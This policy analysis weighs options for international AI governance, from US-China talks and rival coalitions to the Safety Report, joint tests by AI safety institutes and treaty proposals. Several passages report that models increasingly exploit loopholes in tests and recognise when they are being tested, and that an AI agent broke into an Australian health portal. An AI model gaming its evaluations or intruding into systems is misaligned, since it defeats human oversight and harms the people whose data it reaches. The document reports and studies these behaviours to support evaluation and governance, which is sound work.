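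The best-known series of talks on severe risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West. The first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and its statement lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among its authors. The second met in Beijing in March 2024 and issued a consensus statement on "red lines" that AI should never cross. Both statements called for coordinated global action against unacceptable risks such as misuse and loss of control, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Unofficial talks of this kind have also worked on more technical questions: how much computing power should bring a model under special rules, whether developers should register their models, and how to evaluate the risks.

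The ITU also claims that such statements "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". It cites a paper on promising topics for talks between the two countries, but names no official who used a statement and no text that borrowed from one. The timing fits the claim, since the Ditchley meeting came two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the Beijing meeting came two months before both the Geneva talks and the Seoul summit. But governments had already warned of misuse and loss of control at Bletchley, so the ministers in Seoul could have raised these risks without the Beijing statement.

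The official talks offer mixed evidence that the unofficial talks influenced them. The agreement in Lima was about nuclear weapons, which the ITU does not list among the subjects of the unofficial talks. Bessent's wish to compare ways of testing models is closer to their agenda, although by 2026 he could have taken the idea from many places, including his own government's testing centre. Bengio is the clearest link. He helped to write the Ditchley statement, then led the Safety Report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, and now co-chairs the UN Panel, although his reputation may explain all three roles.

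### Are national policies already converging?

If the United States and China were already adopting similar AI rules at home, their negotiators would mostly have to write down what both were doing. Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, argued in July 2026 that the two countries' rules are converging. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, the group found that the United States, China, the EU, India and others are adopting "complementary approaches" to four severe risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation of information, and loss of human control. The group also saw common ground on safeguards such as testing before release and reporting incidents. It proposes a global compact built on these safeguards, so it has some interest in finding that countries already share them.

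The claim is fairly well supported for the list of dangers. Tanner and colleagues write that participants at a Brookings discussion in July also saw international forums converging on the same risks, partly because of the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report.

The argument is much weaker on companies' obligations, since two governments can name the same four risks and still disagree about whether companies must address them. The American order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but developers can decline, and Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The EU, by contrast, can fine companies that break its rules. Triolo's first condition for the channel was that Washington and Beijing set up domestic systems requiring companies to report incidents, which suggests that at least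 one of them lacks such a system.

### Third countries, bad relations and different aims

Critics object that talks between two powers shut out everyone else. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, argued in New Delhi that middle powers could shape AI safety through pooled resources and the size of their markets, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The Australian break-in supports her argument, because the developer was American and the victim was Australian, so a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped. Still, two-way talks don't prevent wider ones, and other countries would also be safer if the two powers avoided a war started by a machine's mistake.

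A more serious problem is that the talks depend on the state of relations. Two years passed between Geneva and the agreement in Beijing to talk again, during which the United States changed presidents. The same negotiators now handle AI and trade, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American limits on chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the détente. The talks have survived one test. Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November, China threatened countermeasures, and three days later the leaders met as planned. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported. An incident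 channel should last longer than a dialogue, since it is most useful when relations are bad, but Triolo thought its survival would depend on how well each side protected sensitive information.

The two governments also want different things from the talks. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, while Chinese commentators hope the dialogue will help bring down the barriers that protect that lead. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) (Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI worldwide) argued that technology and trade barriers raise costs and leave less room for cooperation, and expressed hope for joint research and closer ties between the two industries. Beijing may lose interest in the talks if it concludes that they will never lead to looser chip controls. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that AI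 needs watching, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Both sides can therefore endorse "human control" without either agreeing to slow down a company.

### Direct talks on the four tests

| | Were the builders there? | Was severe risk on the agenda? | Did anyone promise something specific? | Did they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Yes, both governments | Partly: the risks of the technology in general | No | Nothing to judge |
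| Lima statement, November 2024 | Yes, both presidents | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Yes: people keep the decision to use them | Outsiders cannot check |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, both governments | Yes, though neither text defines an incident | Partly: another exchange by or in November, and a channel with no starting date | Partly: the sides set a date for the exchange; accounts differ on whether the channel was running |
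| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Yes, both presidents | Yes, for military AI | Only in Bessent's account, with nothing in writing | Too early to tell |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists from both countries, who cannot bind governments or companies | Yes, as the main subject | Not their job; they had to reach a common view | Yes, but there is little evidence that officials used it |

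Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A single text in both languages defining a "major" military operation and an "incident" would turn two of the vaguer entries in the table into commitments specific enough for a breach to be identified.

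## The case for national rules and for coalitions led by one power

The United States and China are recruiting partners while they negotiate with each other. The American-led coalition, Pax Silica, deals with the supply chains behind AI, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization offers poorer countries access to the technology. The US government also argues that global forums are the wrong place to govern AI.

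Much of the case for national rules is about accountability, since voters can remove a government that passes a bad AI law but have no such power over a UN committee. National governments can also act faster. UN members needed almost a year to settle how one panel and one annual meeting would work, while a single American export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use worldwide. No summit or UN body has done that to a frontier model. A global body also has to include a government's rivals, who can delay a text or steer it towards their own interests. A coalition of partners who already agree can start work without them.

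### The American position

Michael Kratsios gave the fullest statement of the American view in the New Delhi speech in which he rejected global governance of AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local". He advised other governments against joining international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Anyone designing a forum does face this dilemma, because a forum without power may achieve nothing and one with power takes decisions away from voters. But the dilemma does not apply to forums that produce evidence or agreed testing methods, which can be useful without binding anyone.

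Kratsios also thought a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies, shuts developing countries out of the AI economy and gives governments an excuse for centralised control. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had left unused for decades out of fear. He complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the UN Dialogue, which would not hold its first session for another five months. But he said the public needs safeguards before it will trust AI, and he wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national law to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

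Kratsios's own figures weaken the argument about accountability. He said that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them live outside the United States. Users abroad cannot vote on the rules that American developers follow unless they are American citizens. Their own governments can pass laws, but a small country has little power over a foreign company.

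The US administration is also less opposed to cross-border rules than the speech suggests, and seems to object mainly to other countries writing them. Its executive order of July 2025, excerpted in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), aims to ensure that American standards and "governance models are adopted worldwide".

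This helps to explain why the United States could endorse the New Delhi Declaration at the same summit. The declaration created no new body and favoured "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, found this wording close to the administration's positions. The endorsement also pleased India, the host, at a moment useful to the United States, since India joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of the summit, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

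### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the American approach to frontier models. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defends sensitive government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

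The voluntary access period lasts up to 30 days and comes before a developer shares such a model with other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Partners could include hospitals, banks or power companies, which could then repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

The order is a faster and more practical response than anything the UN has agreed, but it covers only some severe risks. Its threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a pathogen or tended to evade human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new route for attacks, which fits this narrow focus. The government's specialists in testing models, at the Center for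 AI Standards and Innovation, may also have little involvement. Tanner and colleagues note that the Center's parent agency has only a consultative role, and that it isn't clear whether the Center's evaluations will connect with the new scheme.

The order gives no role to allies or international bodies, and because the benchmarks are classified, other governments will learn the results only if the United States shares them. Some sharing may follow. Two weeks after Trump signed the order, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Supporters of coalitions favor this sort of quick arrangement among friendly countries, though the United States would presumably decide who counts as trusted.

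A harder problem for purely national rules is that governments also buy AI products. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The government that judges which models are dangerous therefore also presses developers to drop some of their restrictions, and no outside body can examine how it balances these two roles.

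### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. Ten more joined at the Washington summit in June 2026, among them the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. By August there were 25 signatories. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

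The founding declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is non-binding. The signatories encourage joint work on "strategic stacks" of technology, including frontier models, and want to reduce "excessive dependencies" on unreliable suppliers. They also object to dumping and overcapacity, which are common Western complaints about China, but they do not name China.

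The declaration says almost nothing about severe risk. The closest passage calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity but doesn't explain what would make a system trustworthy. The declaration doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or testing. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published, the signatories add a plan to explore exporting their AI technology together. They want "secure and trusted" AI but again don't name a danger.

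Funding for Pax Silica is modest so far. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. By comparison, Kratsios had said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The funds come from an existing programme for the chip industry. The first project is a system to certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through ports, starting with a trial in Panama. Participants in the Brookings discussion in July expected more money to follow, but several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

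Pax Silica could still matter for safety. Its members control many of the steps in making advanced chips, so if they ever agreed on a rule for dangerous models, they could refuse to supply a developer who broke it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some people already see the coalition as a "club" whose members could enforce such chokepoints. Tracking chips might also help governments learn who can train a frontier model. But nobody in the coalition has proposed either use, and the State Department says Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper.

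Many members are more immediately worried about access to American AI. After the hold on Anthropic's models, they wanted reassurance that Washington would not cut them off. The export-control order showed that a national government can act quickly, but it also made clear to US partners that they have little say in such decisions.

### China's case for the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. China's argument for it starts with the countries that other forums have left out. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said at a meeting with his Pakistani counterpart in Shanghai that the Organization would let all countries, especially those of the global South, benefit equally from AI and would prevent an "intelligence divide" (吳, *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* [China founds World AI Cooperation Organization with 29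 countries]). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a way to practise multilateralism through wide consultation and shared benefits.

Xi Jinping made the same case at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars and promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also called for more awareness of risk and for AI to stay under human control, and he criticised governments that stretch national security to cover AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) (Agreement of 29 countries on a new organisation for international cooperation in AI). China has an interest in making that criticism because the United States justifies its limits on chip exports on national security grounds.

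Guterres attended and was friendly. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, from the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, quoted him as telling the conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The United States did not sign.

### What members have signed

Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that ten of them were African, more than a third of the total, although participants in the Brookings discussion remarked that the Organization had few African members. They also remarked that it had no Western members, which is broadly right.

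Nine more countries signed later, bringing the number of founding members to 38. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight of them signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

The agreement seems to place few obligations on its members. The official summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), describes an independent organisation headquartered in Shanghai that is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but it lists no duties for members. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, adds three main functions: aligning technical standards, making systems work together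 and supporting open-source AI. Kazakhstan's summary of the draft, carried by the Russian news site Mail.ru, limits the work to civilian uses and mentions common approaches to safe development. None of these accounts includes an obligation to test a model, report an incident or withhold anything.

After the signing, China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua that China was the first country to do so. Russia accepted it later that month. The Russian business site Klerk reports that both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it took effect on 26 November, but that date may apply only to the decree, so it is uncertain whether the Organization legally exists yet.

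Some participants in the Brookings discussion said the Organization was for show. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download and adapt than through diplomacy. That is a fair criticism of the Organization, although the released models also support China's claim to be sharing the technology. China's own laws already use risk categories from the Safety Report, so accounts of the agreement probably omit severe risk for diplomatic reasons rather than because Beijing is unaware of it. Countries that want access to AI are unlikely to join a body that begins by setting limits.

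### The two coalitions on the four tests

| | Were the builders there? | Was severe risk on the agenda? | Did anyone promise something specific? | Did they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | The United States and major chip-making countries, but not China | No; "trustworthy systems" is the nearest phrase | Not on severe risk; the United States offered money for a scheme to track shipments | Too early to tell |
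| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, but not the United States | Barely: "safe" AI is an aim, and Xi spoke of human control | Not on severe risk; Xi offered 5,000 training places, separately from the agreement | Too early to tell, though China and Russia have formally accepted the agreement |

The American and Chinese coalitions each include one of the two governments that matter most, so either could in principle produce a serious commitment covering half of the problem, but neither has tried. Both want more countries to use AI. The American coalition focuses mainly on supplying it, and the Chinese one mainly on sharing it.

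### Do they split the world into two camps?

Several people at the Brookings discussion feared that the two coalitions would reinforce a habit of seeing AI governance as a contest between two powers. Bengio had similarly told Fortune in New Delhi that he did not want a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world".

The practical danger is clearest in technical standards. Kratsios announced an American initiative on standards for AI agents, and the Chinese-led Organization also intends to align standards among its members. Participants at Brookings thought the two countries might adopt different standards for agents in particular. An agent built to one bloc's standards could still act on computers in the other, where nobody had agreed on how to identify it or shut it down.

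Competition for members may also discourage both leaders from requiring safeguards. If Washington made access to its models depend on safety tests, a government that disliked the tests could turn to Shanghai, and Shanghai could lose members to Washington in the same way.

Supporters of the coalitions can reply that they bring in countries that gained little from earlier forums. Only four of the Organization's first 29 signatories (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UN Dialogue was open to all 29, but it had no computers, models or money to give them. Kratsios named finance and a shortage of technical skills as the main extra barriers for developing countries, and promised loans and volunteers to help. A government with no AI industry may gain more from two powers competing for its cooperation than from attending a meeting where neither offers anything.

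That reply is convincing about access to AI, but it does not show that anyone will be safer. The division is also older than either coalition. The United States put the Chinese technology company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, years before anyone joined Pax Silica.

The two camps also overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese-led agreement in July, and its president told the Shanghai conference that the new Organization could become a leading institution for AI worldwide. Companies in several countries use both American and Chinese models, partly because the Chinese ones can be cheaper or easier to get. Governments and companies that depend on both suppliers have good reason to want one set of safety tests that both accept.

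## The case for scientific and technical bodies

Specialists would have to write any safety test that both the American and Chinese camps accept, and they may agree on one sooner than diplomats agree on policy. Two engineers who disagree about whether governments should restrict a model can still run the same test on it and compare their scores. Later rules will need this work, because regulators can't enforce a limit on a dangerous capability until laboratories in different countries get the same result when they measure it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the international network of AI safety institutes, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model tests to be valid and reproducible.

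*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, argues that governments needed a shared scientific understanding before they could make progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it never guaranteed cooperation. Reaching that understanding can take a long time. Climate scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, and governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. In 1995 the panel wrote of a "discernible human influence" on the climate, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

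### How the Safety Report is made

In 2023, governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, initially for one year. Britain set the procedures alone and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. His team presented an interim version at the Seoul summit and published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It summarises research published before December 2025 and presents no new experiments. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel of people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

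Country nominees can object to a passage, but the writers decide whether to change it. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, 195 governments approve the summary line by line. China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine each nominated someone for the 2026 edition. The printed list of nominees, which may be incomplete, includes no one from the United States. Many of the writers and reviewers do work at American universities and institutes.

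Nominees could record a dissent in the interim version, and Ireland's did, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". The 2026 edition notes in the text where experts differ or evidence is missing. Its disclaimer says that the contents do not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. These practices let scientists from rival countries work on the same document, but they also let a government say later that it never agreed to a particular finding.

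### What the two editions conclude about severe risk

Both editions concluded that the AI systems of their time could not yet permanently escape human control. The 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed widely about the future. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that systems had improved at relevant skills such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests and to recognise when they were being tested. The UN Panel later reported the second finding too.

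The warnings about biological weapons became more concrete. The 2025 edition reported that new models could give technical help with known pathogens, and that one leading developer had raised its estimate of the risk from low to medium. By 2026, several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Failing to rule out this help is weaker evidence of risk than showing that a model provides it. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody knows how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold attackers back.

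Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

These findings describe AI in late 2025, some months before an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health portal. Bengio and colleagues count an incident as loss of control only if people have no clear way to regain control. The break-in did not meet that definition, but the next edition will have to deal with cases like it.

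### Have governments used it?

Britain's AI minister called the report's 2026 edition an essential tool, and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that safety and security "remain critical priorities". But the declaration from the New Delhi summit, which Vaishnaw's government hosted later that month, left out the report's findings on severe risk.

The best evidence that governments use the Safety Report comes from China, whose laws borrow its categories of risk. Ministers in Seoul had the interim version when they named the two severe risks in their statement, so it may have helped them to be precise. Both examples concern the report's influence on how governments describe the danger. It is much harder to find a rule that a government adopted because of the report.

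### One assessment or two?

Pouget and colleagues argued in August 2024 that no single body could produce everything governments need from a scientific assessment. A report that covers every country's concerns earns political support, but it takes longer and gives governments more to argue about. A report limited to the dangers of frontier AI can come out quickly, but it frustrates governments that worry more about missing the benefits. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the newest information, most of which companies hold.

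They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would take several years to produce the first, which would cover benefits as well as risks. Governments would help draft it, as they do for the climate panel, whose reports take five to seven years. Their involvement would make the report harder for them to disown. Independent scientists would write the second report at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might approve its list of questions but would have no say over the answers.

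The faster report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates and called their ratings initial indications:

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust in political disputes | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

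The institutes had technical staff and links to developers, but they were new and came from a small group of friendly countries. The OECD had long experience of yearly expert reports, but it needs its 38 members to agree and does not include China. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations, had the widest membership of the three and usually raised its money project by project. (At least one of the paper's contributors had also worked on the Safety Report, so the group was not neutral about whether it should continue.)

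The current Safety Report comes close to the faster report they had in mind. Independent scientists write it every year, and in 2026 they narrowed its scope to complement the UN Panel, dropping subjects such as copyright, privacy and environmental damage. But none of the three candidates has become its host. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's institute, still run it, so a change in the British government's priorities could still affect it.

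The UN Panel is much further from the proposal, because it reports every year and governments do not approve its text. In these respects it resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues thought would work less well for AI. They feared that a report written by scientists alone under the UN would say less about AI's risks and still fail to win governments' backing. The Panel has so far proved them wrong about the risks by warning of them plainly, but their fear about governments' backing looks better founded, because no government has had to endorse those warnings.

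There are two fast expert reports, and Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, which makes coordination easier. There is no report that governments approve line by line. Such a report might well have taken years and come out weaker, but diplomats would then have had a document that their own governments had accepted.

### The network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes test models themselves instead of summarising other people's research. Their international network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). ANSA's *The International Network of AI* (2024) lists the network's four priorities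 as research, testing, guidance and inclusion.

Politics shaped the network's membership from the start. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul and were possible members, but the US government announced that the last place would go to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China has never been a member. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the United States would be the first chair.

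In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain is the coordinator. A press release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A change in American policy probably mattered too. The Trump administration had already renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety.

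NIST, the Center's parent agency, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the Center takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's name does not change how a test of whether a model can help with a pathogen works. The new aims are more likely to affect which tests the members choose to develop.

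### Three joint tests

The first exercise, in autumn 2024, showed why this work is necessary. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the Americans scored it at 96.4% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

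Three national teams got different scores for the same model on a reading test, though none of them made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the American team, which wrote detailed instructions and had it reason step by step. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a law had set a danger threshold of 80 on a test like this, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the other two.

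For the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore led tests of two models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, which asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy and theft of intellectual property, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against the prompts that tried to trick the model. The results come from one run per language and, for most languages, only a few human reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

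The network published its third exercise in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The members tested AI agents. In one half of the exercise, agents worked through about 1,500 tasks that could involve fraud or leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents handled about 40% of tasks safely in English, whereas the best results in the earlier tests of conversation had reached 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. The members also tried using AI models to judge the agents' behaviour, but their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers about a quarter of the time, usually by being too lenient.

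The other half tested hacking skills. Technical faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but UK AISI warns that the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. In a safety test, such an error can make a risky model look harmless.

The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not among the participants named for the other two, either by Vij and colleagues or in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report on the agents. The published accounts do not explain why.

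### What the institutes have agreed so far

In February 2026 members published eight points of agreement about testing in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Some are very basic, such as "evaluations should be done for a reason". Others, such as the point that testers should report their methods fully enough for someone else to repeat the work, would have prevented the confusion of the first exercise. The members left five questions open, including how much testers should publish when the details could help an attacker. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as test questions about chemical and biological weapons.

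The first full guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. In it, NAAIMES covers tests that a computer can mark automatically, and leaves out:

- tests of AI agents
- deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards
- measurements of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- experiments on whether a model makes people better at a harmful task

Most evidence about severe risk comes from tests on that list. NAAIMES reasonably chose automated tests because new testing organisations will probably start with them. Agents come next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But after almost two years, the network has no common method for measuring the dangers that led governments to create the institutes.

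### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies have most of the information that outside scientists want. In 2023 industry produced 51 notable AI models, compared with 15 from universities, and by 2022 more than 70% of new AI PhDs were going to industry, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*.

Leading developers share some of this knowledge with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information on flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to misuse models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It also publishes papers on how to test for biological and cyber risks and how to write a safety framework.

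If one company finds a new way to get instructions for a weapon out of its model, the same method will often work on its competitors' models, and a warning lets them fix the flaw quickly, before someone uses it. Companies can share such details more freely with each other than with a summit of 60 governments.

The public, however, can see the Forum's papers but not the warnings members share, so outsiders can't tell how often members share anything or whether they withhold embarrassing information. The members also fund and govern the Forum, so it is unlikely to criticize one of them publicly. They score higher than other companies on keeping the Seoul commitments, but they are also among the richest developers and might have done so without the Forum. All six companies are American, so a warning shared through the Forum does not reach developers in China.

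### Access, politics and the limits of expertise

The institutes can test only the models they can access. The first two joint exercises and the hacking tests used models that anyone can download. To examine an unreleased model from a leading company, an institute usually needs the company's consent, and a company that dislikes the results can be less helpful next time. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries, possibly the institutes themselves, collect data from companies, remove what is commercially sensitive and pass the rest to scientists. They thought that reporting requirements and legal protection for companies that share data, both of which only governments can provide, might encourage accurate answers.

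The network is also vulnerable to national politics, because each institute depends on its own government. In the United States, the consortium set up to advise the institute grew to about 280 organisations, but FedScoop found no public record of its meetings or results before the government renamed it in May 2026. Even so, the network has lasted better than the summits' agreement on severe risk, and the United States is still a member despite opposing global governance of AI. A sceptical government may find technical work easier to tolerate when its name attracts little attention.

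Critics also object that reports and testing guides bind no one. That is true, but a regulator can make a testing method binding later, and will write a better rule if the method already works. A more serious limitation is that expertise cannot settle what counts as too dangerous. Specialists can measure how often a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but whether that rate is too high depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the model's benefits, a question the summits have left open.

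### Scientific and technical bodies on the four tests

| | Were the builders there? | Was severe risk on the agenda? | Did anyone promise something specific? | Did they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Partly: leading companies reviewed it and China nominated an adviser, but the United States is not on the 2026 list | Yes, as the main subject | Not its job; it had to produce an assessment | Yes: an interim version and two full editions, and China's laws use its categories |
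| Network of AI safety institutes | The United States is a member, but not China; companies attend some meetings | Partly: hacking skills, but no joint test on biological weapons or loss of control | Yes: joint tests and shared guidance | Largely: three exercises and a first guide, which leaves out most tests of severe risk |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large American developers, but no Chinese ones | Yes | Yes: to share information on flaws, misuse and dangerous capabilities | Outsiders cannot check |

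## The case for a binding treaty and an agency to enforce it

People who want a binding treaty point out that no international body can make anyone stop building a model, even if scientists tell governments it is dangerous. They argue that if a single model could help someone start a pandemic, or could slip out of human control, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer in the world. Voluntary promises cover only the developers who make them, and those developers can change their minds.

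*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that states need agreements that others can verify and enforce, because they have strong incentives to gain an advantage by breaking joint commitments. It also urges governments to design these arrangements early, because a government surprised by an AI crisis may respond badly.

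A treaty without an agency to enforce it can fail completely. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to catch. In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections, but the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them for fear of losing trade secrets (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The talks collapsed in 2001. AI companies guard their secrets at least as closely, so data centre inspections would probably meet the same objection.

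### Eight proposed institutions

Most plans for new bodies borrow from older ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four types of body that governments could create from scratch or build out of existing organisations. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes four institutions that would support one another.

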